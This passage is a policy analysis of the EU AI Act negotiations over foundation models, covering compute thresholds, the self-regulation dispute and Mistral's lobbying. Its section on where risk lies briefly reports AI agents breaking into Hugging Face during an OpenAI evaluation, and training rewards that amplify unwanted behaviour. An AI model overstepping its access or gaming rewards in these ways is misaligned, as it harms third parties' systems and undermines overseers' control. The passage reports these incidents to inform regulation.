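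The estimate covers technical work but not legal staff, a large omission given DigitalEurope's complaint about spending on lawyers. Stanford CRFM also said it could not confidently estimate costs for the upper tier, where it proposed internal red-teaming, external audits and the reporting of harmful incidents. It expected these to cost little compared with building such a model.

Stanford CRFM proposed placing models in the upper tier according to their demonstrated impact on society, measured for example by the number of paying customers, applications or queries. The AI Office would have set the threshold. This would have spared a young company with few customers the heavier duties, however much computing power it used. But a dangerous new model would also have escaped them until many people were using it.

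### Codes without sanctions

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November, the day before the joint paper became public. According to Silicon UK, Benifei told Reuters that the affair showed "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders". A company's promise may last only as long as the people who made it remain in charge. The episode was weaker evidence than Benifei suggested, because nobody had shown that OpenAI was breaking a safety commitment, and Altman returned within days. But it brought Parliament's position support from inside the Council. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digitalisation, said the events showed a "lack of transparency" and a dependence on a few influential companies, and underlined the need for regulation.

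The Future of Life Institute cited a better precedent. X, formerly Twitter, had signed the EU's code of practice on disinformation and later left it, and the Commission could not prevent this. The institute also considered model cards too weak, because developers write their own and no outsider has to check them. But it went too far in describing the three governments as exempting models "from regulation entirely", since their paper made model cards mandatory and allowed for sanctions later.

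According to the letter to the German government, a voluntary code would fail even if nearly every developer followed it in good faith, because a single unsafe model could endanger the public. This argument depends on models being able to cause harm on that scale, but if they can, a purely voluntary system is hard to defend.

Other groups added more political pressure than new arguments. On 26 November, the science and democracy organisation Atomium wrote to Macron, the Italian prime minister Giorgia Meloni and the German chancellor Olaf Scholz that companies regulating themselves might put profits before public safety. Agnès Callamard, secretary general of Amnesty International, called "innovation versus regulation" a false dichotomy that technology companies had promoted for years. Her examples of harm involved AI in surveillance, policing, welfare and border control, uses that France's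 approach would also have left open to regulation.

Davies reported a YouGov poll in which more than two-thirds of respondents in France, Germany, Italy and Spain supported regulating foundation models. ControlAI commissioned the poll while running its *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act*, and the poll's question about liability contrasted the companies that made models with small businesses taking the blame. The result is weak evidence of public opinion on tiers.

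### Breton's criticism of Mistral

Thierry Breton, the French commissioner for the internal market, also sided with Parliament against the French government. Open Future quotes him as saying, "Big Tech and AI startup Mistral do not represent the public interest". He seems to have been speaking at an event for start-ups and investors in Marseille in late November. HyScaler's *Empower Ambitions* (2023), a software vendor's blog post and a poor source for exact words, says that he considered lobbying normal but thought Mistral was protecting its own business. He contrasted Mistral with the non-profit laboratory Kyutai. An unnamed lobbyist for a French technology company objected that the public could use Mistral's work just as freely.

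Later events seemed to strengthen the criticism. In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, Green members of Parliament then asked Breton and his fellow commissioner Margrethe Vestager to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. Corporate Europe Observatory also reports that the German company Aleph Alpha insisted in lobbying papers on regulating only applications, which was less than it had accepted in its public statement of 24 October.

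### The working paper of 24 November

Parliament's negotiators replied in writing to the joint paper on 24 November. According to DLA Piper (2023), they accepted codes of practice only if the codes complemented legal transparency duties for all foundation models and if small companies, civil society and academics drafted them. They wrote that an approach "based entirely on self-regulation cannot produce safe AI systems" (quoted by Open Future).

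For models with systemic risk, Parliament wanted binding duties on:

- transparency and documentation;
- internal evaluation and testing, including red-teaming;
- cybersecurity;
- standards to reduce environmental impact.

Basic research, development and prototypes not yet on the market would fall outside the rules. The list of duties was shorter than Article 28b's and included only internal testing, whereas Spain's proposals had included outside auditors. Parliament did consider letting the AI Office examine the documentation and evaluate the models itself, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Parliament also suggested criteria for the upper tier that could change with the technology.

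The two sides discussed foundation models at another technical meeting on 27 November and made no progress. Spain told Parliament that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, although the revised mandate in its note to the governments the next day contained some legal duties. The governments' ambassadors were to discuss that mandate on 1 December, five days before the last scheduled trilogue.

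## Where the two sides differed, and what the evidence shows

The Commission broke the deadlock with a compromise text, which DLA Piper reported it circulated on 19 November 2023, the weekend the joint paper reached the press. The text replaced "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models", kept two tiers and introduced codes of practice. The law firm Taylor Wessing judged in *AI Act at risk* (2023) that the compromise weakened the rules overall. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, called it "weak sauce" compared with what Parliament wanted and expected the law to slip into 2024.

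In its note of 28 November, Spain kept the same structure and assured the governments that the text held "only very limited obligations". The last political trilogue opened on 6 December, and negotiators settled the rules on models within its first 22 hours, according to Agence Europe. A draft from 6 December, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), shows how far the text had moved since Spain's note.

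| Subject | Spain's note, 28 November | Draft of 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that puts a model in the upper tier | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Business users | 10,000 in the EU also put a model in the upper tier | No such trigger |
| Standardised evaluation | All models | Upper tier only |
| Adversarial testing (red-teaming) | Describe it in the documentation, where applicable | Upper tier must carry it out |
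| Energy use | A question for the governments | Upper tier must report it |
| Open-source models | A question for the governments | Exempt from most duties, unless in the upper tier |

The final rules are in Articles 51 to 55 of the Act. Every provider must document its model, inform the companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the upper tier. Its provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act explainer* (2024).

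Observers disagreed about who had won. Agence Europe wrote that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed". Corporate Europe Observatory thought the large technology companies had won, because most of the binding duties Parliament had proposed were gone. The two judged the outcome against different baselines. Parliament did well compared with the joint paper of France, Germany and Italy, since it got legal duties for every model, heavier ones for the most powerful, and fines. But it lost the risk assessment for every model that its own text of June 2023 had included. France got codes of practice as the usual route to compliance and light duties for most models. The model card also survived, in a footnote to both drafts that asked for a recital mentioning it.

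### Would the upper tier have reached European firms?

A standard estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and the training program needs about four more to work out how to correct it.

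Mistral's first model, released in September 2023, had 7 billion parameters. The company did not publish the number of tokens, so take 8 trillion as an assumption:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.4 × 10²³

That is about one-thirtieth of the threshold in the final law and one three-hundredth of the one in Spain's note. The model would have stayed in the lower tier even if Mistral had used several times as much data. It would still have counted as a general-purpose model, for which the threshold is 10²³ operations, according to the compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions.

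Under Spain's note, even a small model below the compute threshold would have entered the upper tier if it had 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A start-up selling access to a popular model could have reached that number, so the French worry had some basis until the negotiators dropped this trigger. France could have asked Spain to remove the user threshold, but the joint paper rejected tiers altogether.

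Estimates of who would be covered varied. The open letter that Gary Marcus quoted in 2023 gave a figure of fewer than 20 developers. In March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that GPT-4 was the only system in the world above the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) cites estimates by the research institute Epoch AI that several flagship models had crossed it by February 2025.

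The companies were content with the outcome. Arthur Mensch of Mistral told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us". Jonas Andrulis, head of Aleph Alpha, said that "a lot of work led to significant improvements on the finish line". These remarks are weaker evidence against the French position than they look, because both men were judging a text their side had helped to soften. Spain's October paper would have required independent auditors for the most capable models, and neither man said that requirement would have been manageable.

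Mistral's models also grew. Mistral said Large 2, released in July 2024, had 123 billion parameters. By the same formula, training a model of that size on about 13.6 trillion tokens would reach the upper tier's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Meta reported using more than 15 trillion tokens for a model it released that month, so Mistral may have entered the upper tier within a year of the deal. Large 3, released in December 2025, has 675 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion for each token, so it would reach the threshold only if trained on about 41 trillion tokens.

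In July 2025 Mistral agreed to sign the code of practice for general-purpose models. That month Mensch also joined other European executives in an open letter asking the EU to pause major parts of the Act for two years. The company could evidently accept the duties but would have preferred that they take effect later.

### Does risk lie in the model or in its use?

In 2023 Parliament's supporters had little evidence of harm from models themselves, as opposed to products built on them. They gained some in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity evaluation run by OpenAI. The independent evaluator METR described the incident in an investigation published in August. No customer had turned the model into a product, so a law that covered only finished applications would hardly have applied.

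There is also evidence that faults arise in training. Anthropic, which develops Claude, runs thousands of training environments in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that a single badly designed reward can amplify unwanted behaviour, and he linked some recently reported incidents to faulty environments. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, gives the details. Parliament's supporters had this kind of fault in mind in 2023.

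Outsiders also cannot easily find out what the developer knows. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up research inside the company. METR had far more access than any customer, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, saying it could help competitors.

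A defender of the French view can answer that somebody was using the model in each of these cases. OpenAI had given its agents a task and tools, and the same model without tools could not have broken into anything. This is a fair point, and the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* already listed access to tools and how a developer releases a model among the factors that affect systemic risk. But the argument stretches "use" to include a developer's own testing. France proposed rules for the systems that companies offer to others, and only a model card for the stage before that.

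Spain's note would have required developers to address systemic risks from selling, deploying or using a model. The negotiators' draft of 6 December added risks from developing it.

The evidence from 2026 counts against regulating uses alone, but it does not weaken the case for regulating uses as well as models. Whether software for ranking job applicants treats older people fairly, for example, still depends largely on how an employer sets it up.

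### Is compute a sound dividing line?

In October 2023 the European AI Forum rejected compute as a criterion, arguing that it was irrelevant to risk and would quickly become outdated. Google, which also had a commercial interest in making this case, warned the same month in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) that thresholds in such a young field "might not be the best proxies for measuring risk".

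Figures Anthropic published in 2026 support part of the objection. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that laboratories set limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. It reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) also reports. Better algorithms had raised capabilities more than extra compute had. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thought that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one training run.

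A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated quickly as training becomes more efficient. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations in December 2023 would take one twenty-seventh as many in December 2026, or about 3.7 × 10²³, which is close to the figure for the small Mistral model above. MIRI's own estimate for 2023 to 2025, which includes the later stages of training, is a 16- to 60-fold fall each year.

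The law's drafters foresaw the problem. Recital 111 of the Act says that the threshold should change over time to reflect, among other things, better algorithms, and Article 51 tells the Commission to amend it when necessary. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026. It is not obvious whether the Commission should raise or lower it. To keep covering models as dangerous as GPT-4 was, the Commission would have to lower it. But the December draft defined high-impact capabilities as those that match the most advanced models, and because those models keep improving, that definition is an argument for raising it.

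The Forum went too far, though, in claiming that there was no correlation between compute and capability. Kaplan still described compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Anthropic's answer to the problem was a lower threshold. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs, as in California's and New York's laws, misses capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), the company has since June 2026 recommended 10²⁵, which the EU already uses.

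Anthropic's disclosure covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the largest Claude models may still have exceeded 10²⁶. Anthropic also did not say how many models fall below 10²⁵, the threshold that matters for the EU.

Other single measures have faults too. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's version of a general capabilities index and o3 scores 149, because later stages of training improved o3. Openness, the criterion the Forum preferred, would have been worse for this purpose, since publishing a dangerous model does not make it less capable.

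Compute is defensible as a first filter if someone corrects its mistakes. The Act kept both corrections from Spain's October paper. Providers can contest the presumption that a model above the threshold belongs in the upper tier, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also move a model below the threshold into that tier, and the system will depend more on its use of this power as algorithms improve.

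### Did Mistral shape France's position?

Campaign groups have based their case mainly on Cédric O, who was France's digital minister until 2022 and then became a co-founding adviser to Mistral and its main lobbyist. As a minister in 2022, he told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation", even if that meant different rules in Europe and the United States. In 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, he wrote that the Act's provisions on foundation models would be "counterproductive" and would in effect prohibit European language models. He also helped start an open letter against the rules, which 150 European companies signed.

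The group adds that France's ethics authority had barred O from lobbying former government colleagues, and that O and Mensch both sat on an advisory committee on generative AI set up by the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne. O and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, argued publicly over the matter in November 2023. Meyer reports that Tegmark thought former officeholders should stay out of politics in their old field. Ten days earlier, Mensch had responded to the substance of the dispute by comparing models to programming languages.

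Macron also invited Mistral and another start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time he had been able "to say something one week" and see the head of state announce something based on it the next. This is good evidence that the start-ups had access to Macron. But Polu did not specify the announcement, so his remark does not show that the dinner changed France's position on the AI Act.

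Microsoft's deal with Mistral in February 2024 is weaker evidence still. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the two companies had planned it during the negotiations. People involved in the talks had noticed the large American companies lobbying less towards the end, and Corporate Europe Observatory infers that Mistral was doing the American companies' "dirty work". But nobody has shown that the deal was under discussion in November 2023, and shared interests would explain the same behaviour.

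Others had also made Mistral's argument before the company was founded in spring 2023. In March of that year, Microsoft told the Commission that the law should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", and OpenAI had said much the same before it released ChatGPT. French officials could therefore have held this view without Mistral suggesting it.

France had itself widened the Act to cover general-purpose systems when it chaired the Council in early 2022, and O's remark in New York fits that policy. It became more hostile to such rules only after ChatGPT appeared and France had a promising developer of its own. The campaign groups take this shift as a sign of capture. It is equally consistent with a government wanting to protect a new industry, which Macron and his ministers openly said they wanted to do.

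In Germany, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and Andrulis attended a cabinet retreat in August. Habeck's ministry took a position close to the one in the company's lobbying papers. But the ministry also had its own motives. An internal memo from April 2023 had recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because the subject was getting so much press.

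Mistral very probably strengthened the French government's resolve and supplied some of its arguments. The public evidence does not show that France would have accepted the tiers without Mistral's influence.

### The rules in late 2026

The dispute then moved to the code of practice for general-purpose models. In March 2025, while experts were still drafting the code, Benifei, Tudorache, Spain's former lead negotiator Carme Artigas and other lawmakers wrote to the Commission to object that the draft made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy optional, the *Financial Times* reported. They argued that this weakened a law they had negotiated. The final code, published that July, names four risks that developers of upper-tier models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It includes fundamental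 rights among the further risks they should consider.

The duties on models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent experts, a channel for whistleblowers and one for companies to report the developer of a model they build on. The idea of letting companies report developers also appears in the joint paper.

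The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, did not change the threshold in Article 51, but it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The EU has therefore begun to enforce its rules on models before most of its rules on high-risk uses, the reverse of what France had asked for.

Enforcement will depend partly on staffing. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the AI Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.
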